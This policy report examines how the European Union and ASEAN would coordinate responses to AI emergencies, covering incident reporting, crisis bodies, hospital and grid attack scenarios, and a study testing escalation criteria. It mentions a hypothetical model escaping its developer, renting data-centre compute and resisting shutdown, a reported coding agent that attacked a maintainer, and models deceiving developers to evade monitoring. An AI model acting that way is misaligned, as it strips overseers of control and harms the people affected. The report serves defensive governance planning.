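The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the procedures for evaluating AI models. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. The Commission can ask for access to a model's source code, its weights and the infrastructure that runs it. To stop the company from watching the evaluation, the Commission can also require it to switch off logging.

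The provision on interim measures is the important one in an emergency. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety, the Commission can act before it opens formal proceedings, including by keeping a model off the market. But it must first find that the provider appears to have broken the Act, so it is doubtful whether the Commission could use this power when criminals misuse a model whose provider followed every rule. Ordinary proceedings are much too slow for a crisis, because a provider has at least 21 days to answer preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

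The July amendments also made the AI Office the sole supervisor of many AI systems that run on their maker's own model, as some chatbots do. For these systems, it can inspect a company's offices, seal its records and order it to keep data. The amendments leave some such systems to national authorities, including those in critical infrastructure and in regulated products such as medical devices. When a national authority asks the AI Office to look into a system, the office has up to four months to say whether it will.

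A Commission order takes effect mainly in Europe. If the Commission had a model withdrawn from the European market, attackers elsewhere could still use it against European hospitals, while European security teams would lose access to it.

The AI Office's ability to use these powers depends on its staff. The amended Act promises it "adequate resources", subject to the budget, and the recitals call for enough permanent employees with deep expertise, but neither gives a number. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, but that included people who work on research funding and industrial policy. The Action Plan says that most of the leading organisations that test models before release are outside the Union, and it does not expect a European evaluation capacity until 2027. Until then, a small group would have to handle an emergency while supervising some of the largest companies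 in the world, and the Act does not require the office to keep anyone on duty at night.

### The cyber crisis system

The Union's arrangements for cyberattacks are more mature. They are based on the NIS2 Directive, a law on the security of 18 critical sectors, including energy and health. An operator must send its national CERT or cyber authority an early warning within 24 hours of discovering a significant incident, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report a month after that. The duty to report depends on the damage, so a hospital must report a significant incident whether or not it knows that AI was involved. When an incident affects several member states, the authorities that receive the notice must inform the other states and ENISA, the Union's cybersecurity agency.

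National CERTs, which EU law calls CSIRTs, exchange technical details through their own network. A second network, EU-CyCLONe, brings together the officials who manage cyber crises in each member state. To help ministers use the technical information, it assembles a common picture of the crisis, assesses the consequences and proposes measures. Neither network can give orders. The Commission takes part in EU-CyCLONe when a large incident threatens essential services and otherwise only observes.

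NIS2 calls an incident large-scale if the disruption exceeds one state's capacity to respond or significantly affects at least two states. The first criterion is very close to how disaster agencies define a catastrophe, and a severe AI-enabled cyberattack would meet it without any change to the law.

In June 2025 the Council, which is made up of the member states' ministers, adopted a blueprint for cyber crises to replace one from 2017. It sets out what each body does at the technical, operational and political levels, from preparation to recovery, and covers cooperation with the military and NATO. The blueprint is a recommendation, so governments are not legally bound to follow it, but it is useful because it tells duty officers whom to call.

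The Cybersecurity Reserve, which the Cyber Solidarity Act created in 2025, provides practical help through private security companies that the Union has hired in advance. National authorities can request a team for a serious incident, and ENISA, which runs the Reserve with €36 million, must answer within 48 hours. Because the common budget has already paid for the teams, the Reserve avoids the free-riding problem that the shared response team faces in the economic theory. If all the requests come in the same week, the Reserve has to rank them by criteria such as severity and the importance of the victim. States can convert booked services they do not need for emergencies into preventive work, and the Commission now urges governments to use this option to scan their systems for weaknesses.

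That advice comes from the Action Plan of July 2026, the Commission's main response to AI models that can find and exploit software flaws. It is a policy paper and creates no duties for companies. Most of its nine key actions concern prevention. By the end of 2026, ENISA and the Commission's research centre are due to build a secure platform where operators can test AI for their own defences. They are also due to start a pilot in which sponsors help volunteers repair open-source software that critical infrastructure depends on. The plan also announces a competition to develop AI that can fix vulnerabilities, since AI now finds them faster than people can repair them.

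The most original item is a guide, which the European Commission promises by the end of 2026, on how developers should give European hospitals, utilities and authorities access to their strongest cyber models. Developers increasingly release these models only to selected customers, and the Commission complains that they rarely explain how they choose. The guide should include contingency measures in case a company or a foreign government withdraws access. This is a good idea, but the guide will not bind developers, and a region cannot replace a frontier model at short notice.

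Member states were supposed to write NIS2 into national law by October 2024, but in July 2026 the Commission was still calling on them to transpose and implement the Union's cyber rules "as a matter of urgency". Hospitals in a state that has not done so may not be under the 24-hour reporting duty.

### Political coordination and the solidarity clause

Some crises need decisions that cyber officials cannot take, such as whether to close a border or blame a foreign government. For these, the Council has the Integrated Political Crisis Response (IPCR). The member state that holds the Council's rotating presidency can activate it on its own initiative or at another state's request. In the lighter mode, the Commission and the Union's diplomatic service write joint situation reports for all the member governments. In full activation, the presidency also calls round-table meetings of ambassadors,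 EU officials and outside experts, who prepare decisions for ministers.

The Council presidency activated the EU's Integrated Political Crisis Response arrangements for COVID-19 in late January 2020, at first only to share information. It moved to full activation on 2 March, after Italy's request for masks had gone unanswered. The arrangements improved the flow of information but could not increase the supply of masks. They can be used for a crisis of any cause, so an AI emergency would qualify.

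The last resort is the solidarity clause, Article 222 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If a member state suffers a terrorist attack or a natural or man-made disaster, the Union must mobilise all its instruments, including military resources that member states make available. The other states must also assist if the affected state's political leaders ask. Under a 2014 Council decision, a government may invoke the clause only after it has tried the existing national and European tools and concluded that the crisis clearly overwhelms the state. The request goes to the Council presidency and, through the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, to the president of the Commission. Invoking the clause automatically activates the IPCR.

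No government has ever invoked the solidarity clause. One reason may be that a minister would have to admit publicly that the state cannot cope. Another may be that each state decides for itself what help to send, so the clause guarantees less than its wording suggests. It is still the only rule in the Treaties that obliges member states to help each other in a disaster.

### An attack on hospitals in two member states

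Suppose states A and B both belong to the European Union. At 2 a.m. on a Monday, malicious software begins locking patient records in A's largest hospital. Hospitals in B that use the same supplier fail three hours later. The software sends requests to a commercial AI model in the United States, which rewrites the code whenever a hospital's defences block it. The model's developer has signed the Code of Practice.

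The table shows one plausible course of events. The times at which people notice things are invented, but the deadlines come from the rules.

| Hours since the start | Who tells whom | What the recipient may order |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The hospital in A calls the national CERT, well before its 24-hour deadline | The CERT usually only advises; the cyber authority can give the hospital binding instructions |
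| 4 | Hospitals in B call their own CERT | The same in B |
| 5 | A's CERT informs B and ENISA | Nothing; they compare traces of the attack |
| 8 | Both states' cyber crisis officials convene EU-CyCLONe, and the Commission joins | Nothing; the network proposes measures to ministers |
| 10 | A's civil protection agency asks the Emergency Response Coordination Centre for medical teams | Nothing; the centre passes on the request and other states may offer help |
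| 12 | A asks ENISA for a team from the Cybersecurity Reserve | ENISA can send a company it has under contract; its answer is due by hour 60 |
| 20 | Investigators in A find the requests to the model and call the developer | The developer can close the attackers' accounts |
| 30 | A asks the Council presidency to activate the IPCR | Nothing binding; the presidency can convene governments and prepare decisions |
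| 68 | The developer reports to the AI Office, if the two-day deadline applies | The AI Office can demand information and access and, if the developer seems to have broken the Act, restrict the model |
| 140 | The developer reports to the AI Office, if the five-day deadline applies | The same |

During the first day, only national authorities can give binding orders. A's cyber authority can order the hospital to disconnect its network, and A's health ministry can divert ambulances, but European bodies can only inform, advise and send help. This is probably the right arrangement, because an official in Brussels does not know which wards depend on which servers.

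The call to the developer at hour 20 would do the most to stop the attack. Once the developer closes the accounts, the malicious software can no longer adapt, and ordinary defences have a much better chance. No European rule specifies who should make that call. A's CERT, B's CERT, ENISA and the AI Office might each ring a different person in the company, as the governments did in the grid example, or each might assume that someone else has called. If nobody tells the developer, its reporting deadline may not begin. The Code reduces this danger a little by requiring companies to look for incidents in media and police reports.

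The developer has two days if the hospital's disruption is "irreversible" and five if it is not. With good backups the disruption is reversible, so the company could wait until Saturday evening, almost six days after the attack began. If a patient has died because an ambulance had to drive further, the deadline for the death alone would be ten days, but the shorter deadline for the breach would still apply.

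The AI Office would probably hear much sooner than that. It belongs to the same Commission department as the officials who deal with cybersecurity, so someone who took part in the EU-CyCLONe meeting at hour 8 could tell the office in person. The office could then ask the developer whether the same accounts have approached hospitals in other countries, which may be the most useful thing any European body could find out that day. But an official would have to think of telling the office, and at hour 8 nobody yet knows that a model is involved.

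Restricting the model itself could also cut off some of the companies defending the hospitals, so closing a few accounts is the better measure as long as it works. If the model were open-weight, there would be no accounts to close, and the AI Office could do very little.

If the attack spread to most of A's hospitals and emergency care collapsed, A could invoke the solidarity clause. By then it would already have asked for nearly all the help the Union can give, but the clause could add military doctors and transport aircraft from reluctant neighbours.

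### Gaps between the arrangements

No published European plan appears to connect the AI Office to civil protection, so a national civil protection agency would probably learn from the news that a model had escaped its developer's control. The Action Plan mentions neither civil protection nor EU-CyCLONe. The AI Office could reach the Emergency Response Coordination Centre through ARGUS, the internal alert system that links the Commission's departments in a crisis. But nobody has said publicly which AI incidents should lead it to do so, or what the centre should do with a warning about an escaped model.

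When the AI Office uses its new powers to inspect a chatbot maker, it may use what it finds only for the purposes of the AI Act. Protecting health is arguably one of those purposes, so the rule may not stop an urgent warning to a CERT, but it could easily delay one while lawyers decide whether the warning is allowed.

The July amendments create a further problem. Normally the maker of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the state where it happened. If the AI Office supervises the system, the maker reports to the AI Office instead, which must promptly tell the state where the maker or its legal representative is located. Suppose a tool for sorting emergency calls fails in Portugal, and the maker's representative is in Ireland. The new rule requires the AI Office to tell Ireland but does not require it to tell Portugal. Officials would surely contact Portugal if people had died,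 but a reporting rule should not rely on that, and the amendments could easily have included the affected state.

Defence and national security are mostly outside the system. The AI Act does not apply to AI that states use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and the Treaties leave national security to each member state. NIS2 lets governments withhold information if disclosure would harm their essential security interests. In the hospital case, A's intelligence service might know that a foreign army was behind the attack but have no duty to tell the AI Office, ENISA or B. If a military AI system caused the harm by accident, the AI Act would not require anyone to report it.

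These exclusions were necessary to get 27 governments to agree, and they will not disappear. The Commission is trying to work around them. Its Action Plan promises a working group with the member states, ENISA and the European Defence Agency on the security risks of frontier AI in defence and dual-use systems. It also promises closer exchanges with NATO. The working group can introduce the right people to each other, but it does not give the civilian side a right to information.

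Neighbours outside the Union can use some of these arrangements but not others. Suppose C, the third state on the grid, is not a member and its hospitals use the same supplier as those in A and B. C may take part in the Civil Protection Mechanism, as Serbia, Ukraine and several other non-members do, so it could ask for medical teams. It could use the Cybersecurity Reserve only if it has joined the Union's Digital Europe funding programme on terms that allow this, as Moldova has. C has no seat in EU-CyCLONe unless it has negotiated a special agreement, and it cannot invoke the solidarity clause.

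The developer's report would not automatically reach C either. The AI Act lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators only where a confidentiality agreement exists. C would most likely hear about the attack through a personal contact in A's CERT. Such contacts are often the fastest channel, but C's hospitals would be safer with a formal one as well. A has an interest in sending C the technical warning because both patients and malicious software cross the border.

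### Whether the Union needs a separate AI plan

Some officials will reasonably think that the Union has enough crisis bodies already. The hospital case involved two national CERTs, ENISA, EU-CyCLONe, the Emergency Response Coordination Centre, the Council presidency and the AI Office. Another body would mean another meeting during a crisis. The European Commission takes broadly this view of its cyber laws, calling the framework "robust to technological and threat developments" if governments implement it well. The existing arrangements also apply whether or not a model wrote the malicious code. A comparison of past crises by Wilkinson and colleagues also found that governments respond best through institutions they already have.

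This argument is strong for cyberattacks but weaker for AI emergencies that do not begin with a failure. If a model copied itself out of its developer's control and rented computers in data centres in five member states, no hospital or power company would have an outage to report, and the data centres' operators would see only a new customer who paid on time. Under the Code of Practice, the developer would have five days to tell the AI Office, which supervises AI companies but has no authority over data centres. National cyber authorities can instruct data centres, but they might not know there is anything to look for. The necessary powers all exist within the Union, but it is difficult to bring them together within hours.

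Supporters of an AI-specific plan also argue that EU-CyCLONe's members may lack the right expertise. The members know how to manage a ransomware attack, but they may not know whether a model that has copied itself is likely to resist being shut down, or whether it is safe to cut off one copy before finding the others. People in the AI Office, the national AI safety institutes and the companies are more likely to know, but they have no assigned role in the response.

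A new agency seems unnecessary, and it would take years to set up. A short annex to the 2025 cyber blueprint could cover most of what is missing. It could name a duty officer in the AI Office who answers at any hour, and specify who speaks to the developer for all the member states. It could also require the AI Office to pass any two-day or five-day report to EU-CyCLONe and the Emergency Response Coordination Centre as soon as it arrives, along with a version they may forward to neighbouring countries outside the Union. For a runaway model, the annex would have to list the authority in each member state that can order a data centre to disconnect a customer, though some states may not have one.

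The Council could adopt such an annex as a recommendation, as it did the blueprint, without amending the AI Act. The five-day deadline is also fairly easy to change because it is in a voluntary code. The limit on how the AI Office may use what it learns from inspections is harder to change because it is in the Act itself, so both the Parliament and the Council would have to agree.

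## Southeast Asia's agreements and crisis bodies

ASEAN, Southeast Asia's regional body, has eleven member states with about 700 million people and makes decisions by consensus. It has no counterpart to the European Commission, and no ASEAN body can fine an AI company or order a government to report an incident. Any joint response to an AI emergency therefore depends on what the member governments agree to, either in advance or during the emergency.

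ASEAN has a network for AI safety, a regional CERT and a disaster relief centre, but no published plan appears to connect them for an AI emergency.

### The AI Safety Network

On 26 October 2025, at a summit in Kuala Lumpur, ASEAN's leaders adopted a declaration creating the ASEAN AI Safety Network, or AI SAFE. Its opening lines express a shared interest in realising AI's potential while mitigating its risks (ASEAN, 2025). CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists the network's functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research and helping members develop safeguards. The governments' concerns include misinformation, fraud and cross-border harm.

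Participation is voluntary, and the declaration is not binding. The functions that CADE describes do not include emergency response, so AI SAFE would have no assigned task if attackers used an AI model against a power grid. The network could still help in a crisis, because officials who have run a research project together know whom to call, as the Lao and Thai health teams did when they traced a case of bird flu.

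AI SAFE's place in ASEAN's hierarchy also makes it an unlikely crisis body. The digital ministers meet about once a year, and their senior officials handle business in between. In ASEAN's *Singapore Declaration* (2024), the ministers planned a Working Group on AI Governance to give guidance on putting governance frameworks into practice. AI SAFE supports both the senior officials and the working group. ASEAN's *2026 Hanoi Digital Declaration* (2026) confirms this order, putting the working group in the lead on AI safety and describing AI SAFE as a supporting mechanism. The joint work it lists includes sharing good practice on AI infrastructure and setting up sandboxes, where companies test new products under a regulator's supervision. This is useful routine policy work, but it does not require anyone to be on call at night.

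### What existed by December 2026

Malaysia proposed the network and did most of the preparation. It carried out a feasibility study and consulted the other members before the declaration, according to *Malaysia Champions the ASEAN AI Safety Network to Advance AI Safety* (2025), a statement from the Malaysian government agency MyDIGITAL. The leaders left the digital ministers to decide how the network would operate and who would pay for it.

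The plans became more specific over the following months. The Sun's *Malaysia spearheads formation of Asean AI Safety Network* reported that an office in Kuala Lumpur should begin work in early 2026. In December 2025, the US-ASEAN Business Council expected a dedicated secretariat and a Governing Council of senior officials to provide strategic direction. The digital ministers endorsed the declaration in January 2026, and Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) confirmed the location.

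There is much less evidence of progress after that. In December 2026 it was still unclear whether the secretariat had opened, how many people worked there or who was paying them. The Hanoi declaration mentions neither staff nor money for the network. An outside partner might fund it, as the Rockefeller Foundation did for disease surveillance along the Mekong. Japan is one candidate, since a January 2026 text from its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications includes cooperation with ASEAN on AI safety through the working group and AI SAFE.

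The leaders' summits in 2026 concentrated on the economic uses of AI. In the chair's statement from the May summit in Cebu, ASEAN (2026) welcomed a proposed AI hub for small businesses and looked forward to an AI summit in September, but the paragraphs on digital policy and cybersecurity do not mention AI SAFE. The main digital result of the November summit in Manila was the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, which ministers signed on 14 November and which should enter into force in early 2027, according to Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit kicks off in Philippines* (2026). In May, the leaders had listed cybersecurity and cooperation on AI among the agreement's subjects, but not emergency response. Xinhua's reports on the opening and close of the November summit mention no decision about AI SAFE, though such short reports could easily leave one out.

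ASEAN's agenda changes with its chair every year. The network was a flagship project of Malaysia's year, and it may get less attention from later chairs. Xinhua's *49th ASEAN Summit concludes in Philippines* (2026) reports that Singapore takes over for 2027 with the theme of deeper integration and wider partnerships. Singapore plans to spread the use of AI and make it easier to move data across borders, according to Baharudin's *Singapore to push for wider regional AI adoption, cross-border data flows* (2026). Malaysia is still pressing for safeguards, and during the November summit it called for ASEAN and China to cooperate more closely on AI governance, according to The Star's *Malaysia calls for stronger Asean-China cooperation on AI governance, regulatory guardrails* (2026). A permanent secretariat with its own budget would make the network less dependent on whichever government holds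 the chair.

### The guide on generative AI

The *Expanded ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics – Generative AI*, ASEAN's 2025 advice to its members, concentrates on familiar problems such as false answers, deepfakes, copyright, privacy and bias. It covers frontier and systemic risks in a single page, under a heading that marks them as "for Future Consideration", and its summary describes them as "not widespread in ASEAN at this time".

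These priorities were understandable. Online fraud alone cost people in Thailand 79.5 billion baht between 2022 and 2024, and AI makes convincing scams cheaper. But how widespread a risk is has little bearing on how prepared a state should be for a catastrophe. An attacker on another continent needs only one account with a foreign AI developer to threaten a power grid in Southeast Asia, even if hardly anyone in the region uses that developer's model. The guide also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

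The guide recommends policies in nine areas, including incident reporting. These are suggestions for governments to consider, so they do not oblige a company to report to its government or a government to warn its neighbours. The guide also allows developers and deployers to decide what level of risk is acceptable in their own setting. Two power companies in neighbouring countries could therefore both follow it and still disagree about whether the same malfunction was worth reporting.

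ASEAN's secretary-general has since spoken more urgently, warning in *SG Remarks for WAIC High Level Dialogue on Global AI Governance* (2026) that AI becomes harder to steer towards safety the longer it develops without universal rules. ASEAN's own AI safety arrangements remain voluntary.

### The cybersecurity strategy and the regional CERT

Cooperation on cybersecurity is ten years old and much further advanced. The *ASEAN Cybersecurity Cooperation Strategy 2026–2030* (ASEAN, 2026), which appeared online in July 2026, describes the ASEAN Regional CERT as a focal point for training, information management and crisis communication. The centre, which opened in Singapore in October 2024, connects the national CERTs. These have an agreed mechanism for exchanging threat information and hold an annual joint drill. Under the Hanoi declaration, the regional CERT should also enable joint incident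 response.

The strategy acknowledges that members use different definitions, communication protocols and procedures, and that their officials need clear rules for handling requests for help during an incident. The proposed remedies include a feasibility study on regional crisis response, a template for reporting incidents, and channels through which one state can ask another for assistance. The strategy lists these only as "potential initiatives", without deadlines or budgets. In the European Union, by comparison, a hospital must send its first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours.

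ASEAN will probably carry out some of the proposals, since it had completed 17 of the 19 initiatives in its previous cybersecurity strategy by June 2025. But several of these were training programmes, which are easier to complete than an agreement on who protects what. One of the two unfinished initiatives was a framework for coordinating the protection of critical infrastructure. The Philippines was still leading work on an inventory of the methods members use to decide which infrastructure is critical. Until members compare these methods, a government that buys electricity from a neighbour's power station may not know whether the neighbour gives that station special protection.

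The strategy covers how AI models can help defenders and how they can be used in attacks. It also warns about generative AI tools whose safeguards users have bypassed and a shortage of AI security specialists. Its most direct proposal on AI is a session in which officials and companies share what they know about emerging technologies. An annex lists AI SAFE as a related programme under three goals: building security into products, assessing the risks of new technologies, and improving cooperation within ASEAN. AI SAFE does not appear under crisis response or the goals for the regional CERT.

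The defence ministers have a separate body, the ADMM Cybersecurity and Information Centre of Excellence. The strategy lists it among the initiatives completed in the previous five years and gives it no new task. Defence ministries may well exchange warnings through their own channels, but a civilian CERT could not rely on receiving them.

### From a national incident to the regional bodies

Suppose attackers use a foreign AI model to break into a power company in Laos that sells electricity to Thailand, and substations fail on both sides of the border. The table, based on ASEAN's published documents, shows how the news could reach each regional body.

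| Connection | What the documents provide | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Lao CERT to the regional CERT | A mechanism for exchanging information about threats | A deadline, an agreed report template, a category for AI incidents |
| Regional CERT to Thailand's CERT | Information sharing and coordination in a crisis | A rule on when the regional CERT must pass a warning on |
| Lao digital ministry to the Working Group on AI Governance | Cooperation on policy | A channel for incidents |
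| Regional CERT to AI SAFE | No direct connection | A contact who can explain how the model behaves |
| Lao disaster agency to the AHA Centre | Help if Laos asks for it | A warning from the regional CERT before Laos asks |
| Regional CERT to the defence ministers' centre | No direct connection | A rule on what each may tell the other |
| Any of these bodies to the AI developer | A proposal to set up contacts with companies | One person who speaks for all the affected states |

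The regional CERT's internal procedures may fill some of these gaps, but most of the formal connections are between offices of the same kind. CERTs share information with other CERTs, and disaster agencies with the AHA Centre. Lao engineers could learn within an hour that the attackers' code keeps changing, while the people planning fuel deliveries to Thai hospitals might not hear about it until the next day.

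ASEAN has a Cybersecurity Coordinating Committee for cybersecurity problems that involve several ministries. The strategy lists officials who deal with cybercrime and public information as members of the committee, but nobody from energy or disaster management. It proposes a study on making the committee ASEAN's main body for coordinating cybersecurity. If that goes ahead, adding energy and disaster management officials would be a sensible place to start.

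Laos may also be able to reach the developer indirectly. The ASEAN Regional Forum, a wider security dialogue that includes China and the United States, has worked on a directory of national contacts for digital security. Laos could use it to ask the government of the developer's home country to contact the company. Reaching the company this way takes longer than phoning it directly, but a small state with no contract with the developer may get an answer sooner.

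The ASEAN Centre for Public Health Emergencies and Emerging Diseases would be the natural regional body to respond to a biological attack, but in May 2026 ASEAN leaders were still looking forward to its establishment. They also wanted to strengthen a network of national emergency operations centres, which could share information about an outbreak in the meantime.

### Unequal capacity among members

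The attack in this example begins in a country with few defences. When ASEAN compared national laws for its cybersecurity strategy, Laos and Cambodia had only draft cybersecurity laws, and the Philippine congress had not yet approved a bill on critical infrastructure. Brunei, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Vietnam had laws or regulations in force. The comparison leaves out Myanmar and Timor-Leste.

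A law is a poor measure of how well a country can defend itself. Indonesia issued its regulation in 2022, and ransomware hit a national government data centre two years later. But a company with no legal duty to report an attack may keep quiet about it, so the region could miss the first warning from the places where attackers can get in most easily.

*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (2025), by AI Safety Asia and Brookings, is the most detailed survey of AI governance in the region. It profiles each country in a standalone chapter, alongside a regional report. This suits a group whose members range from Singapore, which has its own AI safety institute, to countries still drafting basic cybersecurity laws, because a regional average would describe none of them. The profiles can help a neighbour work out which ministry is responsible for AI, but they are less useful for judging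 how quickly that ministry would act in an emergency, which only an exercise or a real incident could show.

ASEAN usually responds to unequal capacity among its members with training. A Japan-supported centre in Thailand had trained 2,741 officials by July 2025, and a centre in Singapore had trained 2,033. These figures are attendance counts, so they do not show whether computer emergency response teams now respond faster. Still, training directs help to the weaker members, which benefit most from it.

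Members can also share equipment. In May, ASEAN leaders welcomed the bloc's first shared high-performance computing facility, which offers 4.2 petaflops to researchers from every member state. A single leading AI chip can deliver about one petaflop of the low-precision arithmetic that AI models use, so the facility may be equivalent to a few chips or a few dozen, depending on the level of precision its figure refers to. It could support research on smaller models, but members would need far more computing power to test frontier models thoroughly.

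### Does consensus prevent fast action?

The ASEAN Charter commits members to non-interference in one another's internal affairs and to making decisions by consultation and consensus. The cybersecurity strategy also upholds sovereignty and non-intervention.

Critics argue that these principles let the government with the most to hide decide how quickly the group acts. For example, haze from forest and peat fires in Indonesia regularly drifts over Singapore and Malaysia. ASEAN members signed an agreement on haze in 2002, but Indonesia, where most of the fires burn, did not ratify it until 2014, and severe haze returned the following year. A government whose power company had caused a regional blackout could stall in the same way, and an AI emergency might be over within days.

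Consensus is also fragile when an outside power is involved. In 2012 ASEAN's foreign ministers failed to issue a joint communiqué for the first time in 45 years because they disagreed about how to refer to disputes with China in the South China Sea. If investigators traced an AI-enabled attack to a powerful partner of some members, agreeing on a joint statement that named the culprit would be at least as difficult.

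Defenders of consensus reply that the regional body would not exist without it. ASEAN's members include democracies, one-party states, an absolute monarchy and a country whose military seized power in 2021. Few of these governments would join a network that could inspect their power companies or publish their failures. AI SAFE went from a project that ministers endorsed in January 2025 to a declaration by all the leaders in October, probably because it required so little of them.

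Because ASEAN demands little of participants, it can also keep rivals talking. It holds cyber policy dialogues with the United States, China, Russia, India and Australia, under terms of reference that favour exchanging information over promoting national positions. Since most frontier developers are American or Chinese, access to both governments would be valuable in an AI emergency. When Thailand and Cambodia fought across their border in July 2025, Malaysia hosted the ceasefire talks as ASEAN's chair. American pressure also mattered, and fighting resumed in December, so the talks show that ASEAN can bring warring states together to negotiate, but not that it can keep the peace.

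The evidence that consensus brings in members is stronger than the evidence that it makes them candid. Countries also joined the Mekong network voluntarily, but trust there took years to develop, and AI SAFE has barely begun. Neighbouring countries that are fighting each other are unlikely to share logs from a hacked substation, whatever the rules.

ASEAN's consensus rule is a problem mainly when every step needs a new agreement. The Lao CERT doesn't need the approval of eleven governments to call its Thai counterpart. It may need its own minister's approval, but Laos can change that on its own. ASEAN members could agree in advance that national CERTs will automatically share technical warnings about cross-border infrastructure, while requests for help and public accusations would still need consent each time. Members that aren't ready could join later if all members agreed to allow it, because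 the Charter permits flexible participation in economic commitments and the digital ministers belong to ASEAN's economic branch.

ASEAN is already trying something similar for disasters. In May 2026 its leaders supported a new disaster response framework, ASPECT, with science-based triggers, standby arrangements and quicker customs and immigration checks for relief teams. One reason they gave was the danger of "cascading systemic disruptions", which could include a blackout that begins with an AI-enabled attack. The framework is still under development and its plans include simulation exercises, so disaster officials could rehearse such a blackout with the regional CERT without waiting for a new agreement on AI.

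## Tests of reporting rules and crisis exercises

A rule for reporting AI incidents can miss the most important ones even if it looks complete. Researchers can find some gaps by applying the rule to past incidents, and governments can find others by rehearsing an emergency.

### Eight criteria and ten incidents

In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) designed criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs an international response and tested them on ten cases. They found no earlier work that had tested such criteria on real AI incidents. They started with 27 candidate criteria from AI laws, incident databases and the emergency rules of other fields, and kept eight, which an official would apply in order.

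The official first asks whether AI helped to cause the incident, and then whether existing rules exclude it, as they often do for military uses. The official immediately escalates three kinds of event, even if nobody has been harmed: a model helping someone make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and a developer losing control of its model. For anything else, the official checks whether earlier incidents had the same root cause and, if so, assesses them all as one. The official then considers the type of harm, its severity on a five-level scale, whether containing it takes several countries, and whether permanent damage in one country would affect others. The last criterion covers near misses that reveal a weakness others may share.

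There are three possible outcomes. "Escalate" means countries need to coordinate a response, "alert" means they should share information or offer support, and "discard" means the incident needs no international response.

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Hackers linked to China used Anthropic's Claude Code to spy on critical infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of people without their consent, at up to 6,700 an hour | Escalate |
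| Researchers got into an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, and obtained 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
| About 500,000 ChatGPT users a week showed risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts | Escalate |
| An AI coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its work | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged plot to use the poison ricin | Discard |
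| Israel's armed forces reportedly used AI to identify targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
| Russian military intelligence funded fake news made with AI | Escalate |
| A network of more than 280 websites planted Russian propaganda in material that chatbots learn from | Escalate |

In the Grok case, AI plainly caused the harm, no exclusion applied, and nothing met the conditions for immediate escalation. A single image might have rated only 2 or 3 for severity, which is too low to escalate. But the images had a common cause, so the team assessed them together and judged that their combined severity reached level 4 or 5. Escalation at that point also requires the harm to spread across borders, and images spread easily between countries on the internet.

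This result is open to doubt because Gomez and colleagues also report that the Grok case did not reach level 4 in any category when they used the scale's numerical descriptions. It scored 3 in several categories because the scale does not cover distress or loss of dignity well, and the criteria provide no way to add those scores together. If the team had applied its rules strictly, the case would not have escalated on severity. The espionage case's immediate escalation is also open to doubt, because none of the three conditions for immediate escalation clearly describes hackers misusing a model that its developer still controls.

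The ricin plot matters more for emergency planning. The team discarded it because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved, and the accused already knew some toxicology. That may be right for a finished investigation, but officials often have no such confirmation in the first hours of an emergency. In the grid attack, B's engineers would see only that the power supply was collapsing, and an official who began by asking about AI might discard the incident while it was still unfolding. Neighbouring states would do better to issue a warning whenever a blackout hits two countries, whatever the cause, and ask about AI afterwards.

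The criteria are more useful on permanent damage than the AI Act's single word "irreversible" because they distinguish between containing the damage, regaining control, repairing the technology and returning society to its earlier state. After a blackout, for example, engineers may restore the grid completely even though patients have died.

The same team designed the criteria, chose the cases and judged the results. It varied details of each case, such as the number of countries affected, to see when the outcome would change, and it acknowledges that other assessors might decide some cases differently. But ten cases are very few. Criteria that fail a quarter of the time would still get all ten right about 6% of the time (0.75^10 ≈ 0.06). The test also provides little evidence about false alarms, because the team picked notable incidents rather than the routine failures that officials would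 receive in large numbers. The study of the health regulations by Edelstein and colleagues was stronger because it used many more events and a separate panel to judge them.

### Four ways to miss an incident

The more valuable part of the study is its account of four faults in existing rules, mainly the AI Act and California's SB 53. It compares these rules with the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to report major computer failures and attacks.

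A reporting rule can fail by waiting for confirmed harm. A developer may discover that someone has copied its model's weights but never see the damage, which happens later and somewhere else. Gomez and colleagues argue for reporting before harm occurs when there is little time to act, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and no single organisation can see both the danger and its results. They cite as a precedent the duty to notify the World Health Organization of every case of smallpox.

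They misread the Californian law, though correcting the error strengthens their argument. They describe theft of weights as reportable if it leads to death, injury or property damage. In the copy of the law in AGORA's online archive, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the words about property appear only in the chapter that protects whistleblowers. The reporting duty covers theft only if it results in death or bodily injury, a condition that *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* traces to late amendments. A developer could therefore lose its best model to a foreign intelligence service and owe California no report until the theft killed or injured someone.

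SB 53 has one reporting trigger that requires no harm. A developer must report a model that deceives it to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Gomez and colleagues call this the only trigger of its kind. That seems right for the two laws, but the EU's voluntary code goes further and gives signatories five days to report stolen weights. California's 24-hour deadline for imminent danger helps less than it appears to, because it applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents.

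Rules can also miss harm by judging incidents one at a time. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk in terms of "a single incident", and the AI Act has no rule for adding incidents together. DORA has one, set out in the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024). It treats incidents that are too small to report individually as one major incident if they happen at least twice in six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria. Firms have to check for this monthly.

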